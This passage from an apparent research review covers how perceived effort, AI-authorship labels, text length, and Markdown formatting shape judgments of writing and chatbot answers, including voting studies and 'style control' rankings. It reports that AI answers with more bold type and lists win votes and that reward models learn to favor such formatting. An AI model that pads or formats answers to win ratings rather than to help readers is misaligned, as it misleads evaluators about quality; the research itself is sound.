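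One possible reason for the difference is that the painting experiment gave everyone two times to compare. People told that one painting took 26 hours and another took 4 can see which took more work, but those told only that a poem took 4 hours may not know whether that is long for a poem.

People may also think differently about poems and paintings. In *Of great art and untalented artists*, Cho and Schwarz (2008) brought to participants' minds either the idea that good art takes effort or the idea that it takes talent. They introduced the idea directly in one experiment and more subtly in the other, by asking first about either the quality of the work or the artist's talent. In both, participants took high effort as a sign of high quality only when they had the effort idea in mind. If many readers think of poems as products of inspiration, learning that a poet spent 18 hours on a poem may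 not impress them.

This finding matches the last of Unkelbach and Greifeneder's three steps for fluency, in which a person decides what a feeling of ease means. People can likewise take a long writing time as a sign of care or of a lack of ability.

### Services that show their work

Marketing researchers have found a similar effect in services. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) ran five experiments with simulated travel and dating websites. In one, some people searching for a flight watched an ordinary progress bar, while others saw the site check each airline in turn. The second group rated the service higher, even when they waited as long as a minute. People could prefer a slow site that displayed its progress through the search to one that returned the same results instantly, an effect Buell and Norton called the *labor illusion*.

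They also found that seeing the site work made people think it was exerting more effort, which made them feel they owed it something in return. Together, these two responses statistically accounted for the higher ratings. This differs from the effort heuristic, in which people use effort to guess quality. A diner might tip a hardworking waiter generously out of gratitude without thinking the food is any better.

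The list of airlines also showed people how wide the search was. Someone who sees a site check 20 airlines has good reason to trust that it found the cheapest flight, even if they don't care how hard the site worked. Writers can similarly describe how they did their research, but readers who value the description may be responding to the thoroughness rather than the effort.

### The same work with an AI label

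AI systems can write a story or paint a picture in seconds, so labeling a work as AI-made should make people think it took little effort. *Struggle Premium* (2026) applies the effort heuristic to creative work in this way. Researchers can test the idea by showing everyone the same work and changing only the label.

Labeling pictures as AI-made lowers people's ratings of them. In the first experiment of *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (2023), 119 people each rated 28 images, half of them randomly labeled as AI-made and half as human-made. The AI label lowered ratings by 0.18 points on average, with the largest drops in how expensive (0.45 points) and how skillful (0.30) the images seemed. The paper reports an overall $d$ of 0.51, which is the average difference divided by how much that difference varied from person to person. This is not comparable with the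 $d$ of 0.5 for padded reviews, which compares separate groups of readers.

The pattern fits the effort heuristic, since skill and price are closely tied to labor. However, participants in that experiment did not rate effort. People may also expect AI images to be cheap because anyone can make more of them.

Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, asked readers of fiction to judge the author's effort. The AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two stories of about 200 words each. Each participant read one story, which was credited to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", credited to Claude, or given no author line. Participants rated the story's creativity and originality, how much they enjoyed it and whether they would recommend it, then estimated how long the author had spent on it. The table shows the results for the 254 people in the main analysis, 234 of whom gave a usable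 time estimate. The times are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very large guesses.

| Author line | Estimated writing time | Average rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 148 minutes | 4.72 |
| None | 75 minutes | 4.37 |
| AI | 6 minutes | 4.52 |

People's time estimates were about 23 times higher for the human label than for the AI label, but their ratings did not differ reliably. The difference in ratings was small, with a $d$ of about 0.14 in favor of the human label. With around 80 people per group, the true effect could be anything from a slight advantage for the AI label to a penalty of about 0.45.

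People who thought a story had taken longer to write enjoyed it more. The correlation was 0.29 overall and 0.37 among those who saw the AI label. The effort heuristic predicts this, but the correlation would also appear if people who liked a story assumed it had taken longer to write.

The study's own figures allow a check on which explanation is right. For one story, *The Endless Summer*, the AI label lowered the logarithm of estimated time by 2.48 compared with the human label. Each unit of that logarithm went with 0.40 points more enjoyment. If the estimated time caused the enjoyment, the label should have changed enjoyment by

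$$-2.48 \times 0.40 \approx -0.99$$

Average enjoyment was slightly higher with the AI label, at 4.88 against 4.79. Much of the correlation probably came from people who enjoyed the story and therefore thought it had taken longer to write. The alternative is that something else about the AI label raised enjoyment by about a point, which seems unlikely.

The other story, *Firefly Summer*, fits the effort heuristic much better. The same calculation predicts a drop of 0.61 points, and the actual drop was 0.56. But uneven exclusions weaken this comparison. Todasco and Cesare excluded people who could not recall the author line, which removed 27% of those who read *Firefly Summer* with a human label and 12% elsewhere. If some of them had doubted that a person wrote the story, excluding them would leave a more trusting group, who might also have liked it more.

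The picture and story experiments differ in much the same way as Kruger and colleagues' painting and poem experiments. Each person in the picture experiment saw both labels and could compare them, while each reader of a story saw only one. Seeing both labels also makes it easier to guess what the researchers are looking for. Designs that compare each person's responses with their own also detect smaller effects.

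### Does the label work through effort?

Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Human-made vs. AI-generated*, measured perceived effort in more detail. They showed 618 adults in South Korea a short video of either a hand writing with a fountain pen or a hand performing a finger dance. People had made both videos, but each participant saw one labelled as made by the creator, labelled as AI-generated, or with no label. Participants rated statements such as "Creating this video must have required a substantial amount of time".

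The AI label lowered perceived effort, but the human label did not raise it above the level for unlabeled videos. Lim and colleagues conclude that viewers assume a person made a video unless something indicates otherwise. Todasco and Cesare found a similar pattern among readers, whose estimates with no author line were much closer to those for the human author than for the AI.

Participants who perceived more effort were also more willing to like, save or follow the content to get more of it in their recommendations (correlation 0.54). Lim and colleagues randomly assigned the label but not the perceived effort, so this result has the same weakness as the link between writing time and enjoyment. They also mainly measured what people intended to do, not how good they thought the video was.

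People can dislike AI-made work for reasons unrelated to effort. *Beyond ethics and aesthetics* (2026) lists the use of artists' work without permission, the loss of jobs and unclear copyright. The AI label may also remind people of their general opinion of AI. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, people with a more positive view of AI were more willing to recommend the AI-labeled story, while this attitude mattered much less for the human-labeled one. People who like AI presumably also know that it writes quickly, so effort alone does not explain why they were more willing to recommend the AI-labeled story.

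Pictures may lose value because viewers imagine no person or story behind them. Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (*Humans versus AI*, 2023) found that people liked a painting more when it seemed to tell a story, and that this mattered more when the painting was labelled as made by AI.

Readers who see little effort in a piece of writing may think less of the writer. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), readers learned what share of a text AI had written and explained how this changed their views. Lack of human effort or agency came up in 103 comments, and a loss of human touch in 71. After learning that AI had written 70% of a text, one reader complained of "barely any effort" to proofread it and added, "I can't help but lower my evaluation of them as a person". A reader could make this judgment of the author's character and still think the text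 was good.

Comments like these show that people think about effort when they explain their reactions, but not that effort caused those reactions. A stronger test would tell some readers that the writer spent ten hours prompting and revising the AI's text. If ratings then recovered, the perceived lack of effort was probably part of the problem. Todasco and Cesare recommend a similar experiment, in which researchers vary how much effort people think went into both human and AI work.

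### The reader's ease and the writer's labor

Fluency concerns how easily the reader takes in a text, while the effort heuristic concerns how hard the writer seems to have worked. The two can predict opposite ratings. Suppose a writer spends an afternoon cutting a two-page explanation to a clear half page. The short version is easier to read, so fluency theory predicts a higher rating. But a reader who judges effort by what is on the page sees less work, so the effort heuristic predicts a lower one. If the writer mentioned spending an afternoon on it, both would predict a higher rating.

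The closest thing to a direct test is *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025), which varied how fast AI-written text appeared on a screen. Readers found a medium speed of 600 words a minute the most comfortable and rated the text highest at that speed. The labor illusion suggests that the slowest speed should do best, because text that appears slowly, as if someone were typing it, can look like work in progress. Ease seems to have mattered more than the appearance of work, although readers may have taken slow text as a sign of a slow computer.

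In Markowitz's experiments, readers thought slightly less of scientists when the summaries of their work were simplified. This may be because the simple summaries looked like less work, but the missing jargon could equally explain it.

People can also value something more when it feels difficult to them. *The "Instrumentality" Heuristic* reports three experiments on people pursuing a goal, such as becoming kinder. Because people usually have to work toward their goals, they associate effort with whatever helps them, and so when pursuing a goal they prefer an option that feels effortful to one that feels easy. A student who wants to master a subject might therefore trust a demanding textbook more than an easy one, but someone reading for pleasure would probably choose the easy one.

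### Do readers infer effort from length?

The experiments on effort barely test whether readers treat length as a sign of effort, though this is a natural assumption because longer texts usually take more time to write. Kruger and colleagues told people how many hours a piece had taken, Buell and Norton showed the work in progress, and the labeling studies told people who or what had made the piece. None varied the length of a text and asked readers how much work it had taken.

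Todasco and Cesare's results suggest that length is at best one of several influences on perceived effort. Their stories were about the same length, yet the typical estimate of writing time ranged from 6 to 148 minutes depending on the author line. Among readers who thought a person had written the story, those who read *Firefly Summer* also gave longer estimates than those who read *The Endless Summer*. Readers who know that an AI wrote a text might see little difference in effort between 200 words and 2,000.

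Goldberg and colleagues varied length but did not ask evaluators how hard they thought the reviewer had worked. An evaluator could find a padded review more complete without thinking about effort.

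## What happens to length as a signal when writing costs almost nothing?

A long text is evidence of its writer's ability only if a weaker writer would have struggled to produce it. Weaker writers often no longer struggle, because AI models can write thousands of words in seconds. Recent studies of job applications, scientific papers and admissions essays suggest that good writing has become a weaker sign of an able writer. Most of these studies measured how polished or well tailored a text was, so they are only indirect evidence about length.

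### Why length could separate able writers from weaker ones

A *costly signal* is a visible act that is informative because it is harder for less able senders. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in his 1973 paper *Job Market Signaling*, using education as the main example. If less able people find studying harder, fewer of them will earn a degree, so employers can treat the degree as a sign of ability even if the courses teach nothing useful for the job.

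The same reasoning applies to length. Suppose that any writer values being judged able at 100 units of time and effort, and that a page takes an able writer 10 units and a less able writer 25. Readers judge a writer able if the text reaches a certain length. A writer will write that much only if it takes fewer than 100 units.

| Required length | Cost to an able writer | Cost to a less able writer | Who writes that much |
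|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pages | 30 | 75 | Both |
| 5 pages | 50 | 125 | Only the able writer |
| 9 pages | 90 | 225 | Only the able writer |
| 11 pages | 110 | 275 | Neither |

Any requirement between 4 and 10 pages lets the reader tell the two writers apart without evaluating the text. Raising the requirement within that range only wastes the able writer's time. After subtracting the effort of writing, the able writer gains 50 with a 5-page requirement and 10 with a 9-page one.

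Now suppose a machine lowers the cost to 1 per page for both. Both would be willing to write up to 100 pages but no more, so no length distinguishes them.

Length fails as a signal when the machine removes the difference in cost between writers, not when it only lowers both costs. If the machine cut each writer's cost to a tenth, to 1 and 2.5, any length between 40 and 100 pages would still separate them, though readers would have to put up with 40-page texts.

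### How a reader should revise a belief

Real signals are less clear, because some able writers send short texts and some less able writers send long ones. Suppose there are 100 able and 100 less able writers, and 80 of the able ones send long texts. The table shows how likely a writer is to be able, depending on how many of the less able writers also send long texts.

| Less able writers who send long texts | Chance that the writer of a long text is able | Chance that the writer of a short text is able |
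|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 80% | 20% |
| 70 of 100 | 53% | 40% |
| 90 of 100 | 47% | 67% |

When 70 of the less able writers send long texts, able writers account for 80 of the 150 long texts, or 53%. A reader who still trusts long texts as before will be 80% confident that each one came from an able writer, and will be wrong nearly half the time. The reader should also think better of short texts, which now come from able writers 40% of the time instead of 20%. If the machine leads less able writers to send long texts more often than able writers do, length becomes a sign of a less able writer.

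### Job applications

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies Freelancer.com, a website where workers compete for short jobs by submitting a price and a brief written proposal. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. Galdin and Silbert had an AI model score each proposal from 0 to 18, mainly on whether the worker had read the job post and tailored the proposal to it. They also measured how long each worker spent on an application, using click records.

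Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employers valued tailored proposals. Scoring one standard deviation higher for tailoring improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Workers who spent longer on their proposals tended to score higher and, once hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Even then, the average worker spent only about a minute and a half reading the post and writing the proposal.

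By spring 2024, the same improvement in score was worth only $14.85 to a worker. A higher score no longer predicted a five-star rating, and the estimate from the smaller later sample was precise enough to rule out a link as strong as the earlier one. The average proposal grew from 89 words to 111, while the average time spent fell to just over a minute. Proposals that workers wrote with the website's own AI tool averaged 155 words, and those that took longer to write got lower scores.

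Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Real employers still gave proposals some weight in 2024, so the actual change by then was probably smaller.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used data from the same website, so their results are not fully independent evidence. They examined 5 million cover letters from the eight months around the launch of the AI tool in April 2023, comparing workers whose membership plans included the tool with workers whose plans did not. The correlation between how closely a letter matched the job post and whether the employer contacted the worker fell by 51%, and the correlation with job offers fell by 79%. Only 17% of the letters in their data came from the tool.

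They explain this with a simple model in which AI improves some workers' letters by a fixed amount, so a good letter may come from a good worker or from a weaker one who used AI. If everyone's letters improved by the same amount, their ranking would not change and employers could still use them to compare workers, but in practice weaker writers gained the most.

### Scientific papers and peer reviews

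Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for a similar change in science using 2.1 million preprints, papers posted before peer review. They measured prose complexity from sentence length and syllables per word, and used a detection program to flag abstracts that AI had probably helped write.

Among papers with no sign of AI help, those with more complex prose were more likely to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Among papers with signs of AI help, those with more complex prose were less likely to have been published. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, followed the same pattern.

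Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-written prose often hides weak research. Another possible explanation is that complexity in AI-assisted papers partly reflects how much of the text the writers left to the AI. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that the detector almost certainly misses heavily edited text, so the flagged papers may come disproportionately from careless users. Their study also can't show that using AI made any paper less likely to be published.

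Journal records include the outcome of every submission, which preprint data lack. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* rose 42% after ChatGPT's release, and that AI-assisted papers accounted for nearly all of the increase. Editors rejected 69.6% of papers with mostly AI-written abstracts without sending them to reviewers, and invited 3.2% to revise and resubmit. For papers with little or no AI writing in the abstract, the figures were 43.7% and 11.9%.

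The gap seems to reflect who uses AI heavily more than how AI changes a given researcher's work. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author with more and less AI writing, AI use no longer had a significant effect on the editors' decisions. They think the editors mostly didn't recognize the writing as AI's and were responding to the papers' general quality. If so, the rejections show that experts can still judge research directly, but not that they have learned to distrust polished prose.

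Peer reviews best illustrate how little effort it now takes to produce long text. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) compares reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, where those by the AI model GPT-5 averaged 3,447 words and those by human reviewers averaged 454. Goldberg and colleagues had to pad the reviews in their experiment by hand, but a reviewer can now get a review more than seven times the usual length from one request.

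Reviewers have not generally done this. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) describes a randomized trial at ICML, another machine learning conference, that compared a ban on AI use with a policy allowing limited use. Allowing limited use made reviews 5.5% to 7% longer and left scores and decisions almost unchanged. The trial may understate the effect of AI itself, since some reviewers may have ignored the ban.

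### How quickly do readers adjust?

Employers on Freelancer.com adjusted within months. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored three points higher raised a worker's chance of being hired by 30% to 40%. This advantage began to shrink soon after ChatGPT's release and fell to about 10% after the website introduced its own AI tool. Cui and colleagues found that the tool seemed to help workers get replies from employers at first, though that estimate was only borderline significant, and the benefit faded after two months.

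Polished proposals quickly lost influence with employers, though employers may not have consciously changed their view of what makes a good proposal. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63 over the same period, so they may instead have read each one less closely.

In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues asked 137 students in the Netherlands to write cover letters for permanent jobs at one of four large companies, and let some of them use ChatGPT. Recruiters at those companies, who did not know about the two groups, rated the ChatGPT group's letters slightly higher (by 0.22 standard deviations, a borderline result) but were no more likely to want to interview the applicants. The ChatGPT group's letters were no longer than the others, perhaps because cover letters have a customary length.

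In a second experiment, 401 recruiters evaluated some of these letters. They were no better than chance at identifying which ones students had written with ChatGPT. When the researchers told them which ones these were, the recruiters gave higher ratings to the best letters that students had written without it.

Admissions officers were better than recruiters at spotting AI writing. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), Isley, Gaebler and Goel examined 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy. The program banned AI, but in 2025 a detector classified at least one essay from 56% of applicants as mainly AI-written. Given one AI-written and one human-written essay, the officers would pick out the AI-written one about 70% of the time. They may have done better because they read many essays answering the same questions.

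The officers also gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written, even when measured quality was similar. After the researchers accounted for quality and suspicion, whether AI had actually written the essay made no detectable difference to the ratings. About a third of the suspected essays were written by humans, so some applicants probably lost points because their own writing sounded like AI.

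In the 2023 and 2024 admissions cycles, each AI-written essay lowered an applicant's chance of admission by an estimated 1.5 percentage points, after adjusting for about 400 other characteristics. The unadjusted gap was 7.7 points, so most of it came from other differences between applicants. Admissions officers may also have been punishing applicants for breaking the rules, rather than discounting good writing because it had become less informative.

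None of these studies varied length separately, so they don't show whether readers now discount long texts. Repeating the padded-review experiment with current reviewers would test this.

### What readers use instead

Employers on Freelancer.com relied more on workers' past reviews, which are harder to fake. Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between a worker's review score and hearing back from an employer rose by only 5%, while the correlation for letters fell by 51%. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that journal editors will also rely more on an author's reputation and university. Both cues favor established people over newcomers, who used to benefit from a good application or paper.

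Some institutions have replaced writing with something still hard to fake. *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling* (2026) cites news stories about a publication that takes pitches only by phone and colleges that are returning to oral exams. A phone call restores the difference in effort between people who understand the topic and people who don't, because those who don't will struggle to answer questions about it. It also takes up the listener's time, which is why institutions liked written applications.

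In *Ignore the Writing*, the computer scientist Vassilis Kostakos (2026) proposes giving up on writing as a signal altogether. Researchers would submit a 1,500-word brief, which human reviewers would judge on whether the work is worthwhile, and an appendix of any length, which AI would check for errors. Because the brief has a fixed length, authors would gain nothing by padding the part that people read. Kostakos presents the idea as a provocation and has not tested it.

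### The people whom the old signal misjudged

Making writing easier can also be fairer, since some able people write slowly. Suppose a page in a second language costs an excellent engineer 30. Even a four-page text would cost 120, more than the 100 it could earn, so the engineer doesn't write it and readers judge the engineer less able.

Suppose such people are rare, half of all writers are able, and a machine makes everyone's texts look alike. Readers might then value every writer at the average, 50. The engineer and each less able writer would go from 0 to 50. A fluent able writer who faced a five-page requirement used to end up with 50 after subtracting the effort of writing the pages, and would still end up with 50. Readers would lose out because they would no longer know whom to choose.

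In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, workers bore most of the loss. Without proposals, they competed more on price, and average wages fell by 5%. The lower wages roughly offset employers' losses from hiring less able people.

How unfair the old signal was depends on what readers rewarded. On Freelancer.com before ChatGPT, employers paid for evidence that the worker had engaged with the job post. Galdin and Silbert found no clear sign that they paid for general features such as clear English, a professional tone or a list of relevant skills. Poor English alone therefore may not have hurt workers much. The AI tool mostly helped people look as if they had engaged with the job post.

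Language probably matters more in science. Kusumegi and colleagues estimate that, after starting to use AI, researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions produced 43% to 89% more papers, depending on the preprint site, compared with 24% to 46% more for researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Writing more papers doesn't mean getting more accepted. At *Organization Science*, teams based entirely in countries where English is not the main language were rejected much more often, and using AI did not narrow the gap at the editors' first screening.

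In the admissions study, international applicants' essays improved the most after ChatGPT's release. But 69% of them submitted at least one AI-written essay in 2025, compared with 39% of domestic applicants, so a penalty for AI writing would fall on them more often. Help that only corrects a person's own writing may avoid this problem. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a field experiment in which such help led to more hires, with no sign that employers were less satisfied.

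AI could even make ability easier to see if able people use it better. In discussing the paper *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that AI can either flatten or sharpen the differences between applicants, depending on the conditions. Cui and colleagues offer some evidence that it can sharpen them. Workers who had written better cover letters before the AI tool existed tended to spend longer editing its drafts, and workers were more likely to get an offer when they edited more. An extra standard deviation of editing time was associated with a 0.31 percentage point higher chance of an offer, about half the average rate for AI-assisted applications. However, workers may have edited more when a job suited them, and most sent the AI's draft with little or no change.

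## Do headings, bullet points and visual design make an answer look more credible?

People who vote on chatbot answers tend to pick the one with more bold type and headings, even when researchers account for length. This preference may be sensible, because layout can help readers find and remember what a text says, or mistaken, because a tidy layout can suggest organization or expertise that the writer doesn't have. Experiments show that headings help readers. The evidence that layout makes a writer seem more expert is weaker, since most of it comes from people's comments and from votes on answers that differed in many other ways.

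### How headings help readers

In *Effects of Organizational Signals on Free Recall of Expository Text*, Lorch and Lorch gave college students an explanatory text with or without headings, overviews and summaries, then asked them to recall it. These signals changed which parts students remembered and how they organized what they recalled, but only when the text's topics had a complex structure.

In *Effects of headings on text recall and summarization*, the same researchers also found that headings improved recall of unfamiliar topics but not of familiar ones. When students wrote summaries, headings had a greater effect on whether they included a topic if the text discussed it only briefly.

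One explanation is that headings give readers a ready-made outline. *Effects of Headings on Text Processing Strategies* tested this with a text on 12 topics. Half the students learned to build a mental outline as they read and to use it when recalling the text. Students who had this training, headings or both remembered the topics and their organization better than students who had neither.

When only some topics in a text have headings, readers are less likely to include the other topics in a summary than if the text had no headings at all. A chatbot answer that bolds four phrases might similarly draw attention away from a warning in plain type.

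*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) summarizes a 2018 meta-analysis by Schneider and colleagues of 103 studies with 12,201 participants. On average, headings, emphasis and visual pointers helped people remember and apply material, and reduced the mental effort they reported. The benefit did not depend on how much people already knew, which doesn't fit easily with the difference between familiar and unfamiliar topics.

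These experiments mostly tested memory. Headings also help readers find sections, but a person comparing two short answers rarely needs to search them.

Layout can also affect comprehension much less than content does. *Scrollytelling as an Alternative Format for Privacy Policies* (2026) tested how well people understood the same privacy policies in different formats. People answered an estimated 75.5% of the questions correctly with a version that unfolded as they scrolled, and a "nutrition label" format raised this by 2.5 percentage points. No other format differed reliably from the scrolling version. The difference between companies' policies was far larger, with the odds of a correct answer almost five times higher for TikTok's than for OpenAI's.

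### What people notice on websites

The best-known evidence that design affects credibility is *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?*, a study from the early 2000s by B. J. Fogg and colleagues at Stanford. They asked 2,684 people to judge the credibility of two live websites on a similar topic, such as health or news, and to comment on each. The look of the design came up most often, in 46.1% of the comments, followed by the structure and focus of the information. Readability came up in only 3.6% and the site's affiliations in 3.4%.

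The 46.1% measures how often people mention design, though people often cite it as a measure of how much design affects trust. Someone who distrusts a site because of its claims may still comment on its ugly colors, which are easier to describe. The sites also differed in much more than design. A careful, well-funded organization can usually afford a better designer, so design may have been a reasonable cue to credibility.

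People's stated reasons do carry some information. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) examined explanations people wrote for choosing one AI answer over another. A program that had not seen the explanations identified the main differences between the answers. The person's reason matched at least one of four such differences in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for four features chosen at random. But a person can describe a real difference between two answers that did not influence their choice.

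Readers' reasons for preferring a text can also mix the two effects of layout. In *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025), readers preferred AI-written fact-checking articles to human-written ones, without knowing that AI had written them. They liked that the articles were clearly organized and often began with the main point, which helps a reader, but they also said the articles sounded professional, which is an impression of the writer.

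To isolate the effect of design, researchers have to keep the words the same and change only their presentation. Oppenheimer's experiment did this with fonts, and *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* did it with the speed at which text appeared, but neither tested headings or lists.

### How researchers estimate the effect of formatting on votes

Chatbots usually format their answers in *Markdown*, a notation in which typed symbols become headings, bullet points and bold type on the screen. Researchers have studied its influence mainly through Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, a website where visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by scores calculated from these votes with the Bradley–Terry formula.

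In 2024 the group that ran the site described a way to account for layout in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). It adds a term to the formula for each feature:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B + \gamma d)}}$$

Here $d$ is how much more of the feature, such as headings, answer A has than answer B, and $\gamma$ is the feature's weight. A computer finds the scores and weights that together best fit all the votes. If model A beats model B more often on questions where A uses more headings than usual, the weight for headings goes up. If A wins just as often however it formats its answers, those wins raise A's score instead.

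An answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal one would win about 56% of the time. The same increase in lists, headings or bold type would give a win rate between 50% and 51%.

This method can't fully separate features that occur together, such as length and lists. The weight for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 when LMSYS included length.

The analysis also can't show whether people like formatting itself or whether formatted answers tend to be better, because a model's score reflects the average quality of its answers, not the quality of each one. For example, LMSYS notes that an answer that explains its reasoning step by step may be both longer and better.

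Formatting can also reveal which model wrote an answer. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers replaced everything except the formatting with a placeholder, and a program could often still identify the model. ChatGPT tended to put the key point of each numbered item in bold, while Claude used plainer lists. An analysis of how formatting affects ratings would therefore attribute some of the effect of ChatGPT's other strengths and weaknesses to bold type, unless it included a score for each model.

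### What the votes show

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) compared winning and losing answers in about 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes and in data that GPT-4 had judged. Human voters and GPT-4 both favored bold type and lists, and GPT-4's preference was typically stronger. GPT-4 also favored emojis and links, which the human voters did not.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of formatting alone, which the vote data can't isolate. They took 200 answers containing a given kind of formatting and removed it, leaving everything else the same. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold type 89.5% of the time and the version with lists 76% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. All the judges were AI models, so the results don't show how strongly people would react.

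Movva and colleagues found that when two answers on LMArena were equally long, people voted for the one with more headings, lists and bold type 19 percentage points more often than for the other. They excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems. They did not control for which model wrote each answer, so part of the 19-point gap may exist because models that format heavily also give better answers.

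Zilinskas and colleagues did account for it, using 137,113 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a similar site that the French government runs. The table shows how much the odds of winning rose when an answer had one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival. The last column uses a slightly smaller set of votes.

| Feature | Tested alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language features too |
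|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 27.0% | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| Headings | 22.3% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Lists | 16.8% | 6.6% | 1.7% |
| Emojis | 8.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Code blocks | 4.8% | 0.8% | 2.4% |

Nearly every estimate shrinks as the analysis includes more features, because the features overlap. The estimate for bold type is the most robust, but 11% higher odds mean that the answer with more bold type would win an otherwise even contest only 52.6% of the time. Leaving out model scores would have raised this estimate to 29.1%, so much of the raw pattern comes from differences between models.

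In these French votes, bold type had a slightly larger weight than length, which had mattered most by far in LMSYS's analysis. The two studies measured the differences between answers differently, so their numbers are not directly comparable. They also had different voters and models.

Expertise seems to reduce the preference for structured answers only a little. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to mark which of two answers was more structured, then measured how closely annotators' choices matched those marks. Their measure runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when more pairs differ in structure and when annotators pick the more structured answer more often. It was 0.22 to 0.23 for experts, 0.25 to 0.26 for non-experts and 0.29 for GPT-4.

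On Chatbot Arena, the same measure was 0.17 for structure, the highest of any trait tested, and 0.11 for factual correctness. This gap could arise even if voters care about truth as much as structure, because two answers may differ in layout more often than in accuracy, and a voter may not notice an error.

In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a data set for training AI models, the answers that paid annotators preferred had more formatting overall than the ones they rejected. The annotation software displayed the Markdown as finished headings and lists, which the researchers think made the formatted answers more appealing.

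Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that users of its chat application also preferred longer answers, more formatting, and answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may take the wait as a sign of more thorough thinking, which resembles the labor illusion. But slower models may also have given better answers in ways the analysis missed.

### Where formatting helps less, or hurts

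The votes show smaller benefits from headings and bullet points in some situations, but little clear harm, even in a casual chat or after a simple factual question.

On Compar:IA, 11% of the votes came after more than one exchange with the models. In these votes, a one-standard-deviation increase in bold type raised the odds of winning by 7.4%, compared with 30.1% after a single exchange. Voters who have seen several replies have more evidence about each model and may rely less on how the answers look. But users chose whether to continue, so those who did may have differed in their questions or in how carefully they read.

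The type of task also matters. Zilinskas and colleagues used keywords to sort questions into rough categories, none of which was for short factual questions. In translation, more bold type went with 11.8% lower odds of winning, but the margin of error included zero. Code blocks went with 6.1% lower odds in writing tasks, where the margin of error excluded zero, and 13.1% higher odds in coding questions. These are exploratory results from many comparisons, so one or two could be due to chance.

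Bold type raised the odds by 38.9% for advice and 34.7% for summaries. Among subjects, the largest estimated increases were for politics (63.7%), law (43.9%) and health (36.0%), where a layperson often can't check an answer. That fits the idea that people rely on cues when quality is hard to judge. But the estimates for smaller subjects are imprecise, and Zilinskas and colleagues caution against reading much into how the subjects rank.

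Readers' expectations probably matter as well. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users favored informal language and slang, while annotators in some other data sets disliked informality. The researchers did not report a similar reversal for formatting, but a reader who wants a chatty reply may have little use for headings.

### Rankings with the style removed

The formula that estimates the effect of formatting can also be used to rank models with that effect removed, which Chatbot Arena calls *style control*. When Arena controlled for length and Markdown in 2024, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. In 2025, Arena's *Sentiment Control* extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7, which wrote in a more neutral tone, rose.

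The Llama version on Chatbot Arena was not the one that Meta released to the public. Findeis and colleagues gave the released model the same questions and compared the answers. The Arena version's answers were longer and used more bold and italic type in nearly every case. This does not show that Meta designed that version to win votes, but developers can easily change formatting.

Training can also amplify a small preference. After Zhang and colleagues removed all answers with lists from the training data, their reward model preferred the version with a list 51% of the time. When they added pairs in which the answer with a list always won, amounting to 0.7% of the data, that figure rose to 77.5%.

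The largest changes in rank have been on Compar:IA. On its public leaderboard in July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Many people would find the adjusted order more believable, but that could just reflect what they already thought of these models.

Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared the rankings with seven tests of ability that don't depend on people's votes. If style control removed only bias, the adjusted ranking should agree with these tests better than the raw one. It agreed slightly less well with all seven, though each difference could be due to chance. Across 38 of the models, a broad index of test results had a correlation of 0.717 with the raw ranking and 0.703 with the adjusted one. The index did not include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, so it can't show whether their large moves were justified.

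One possible reason is that better models also format more, so adjusting for formatting also removes some of the credit for quality. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

They also call for an experiment that randomly adds or removes formatting while keeping the words the same. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run one. If people use formatting as a cue because they have little else to go on, formatting should change more votes after one exchange than after several.

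## How much do spelling and grammar errors cost a writer?

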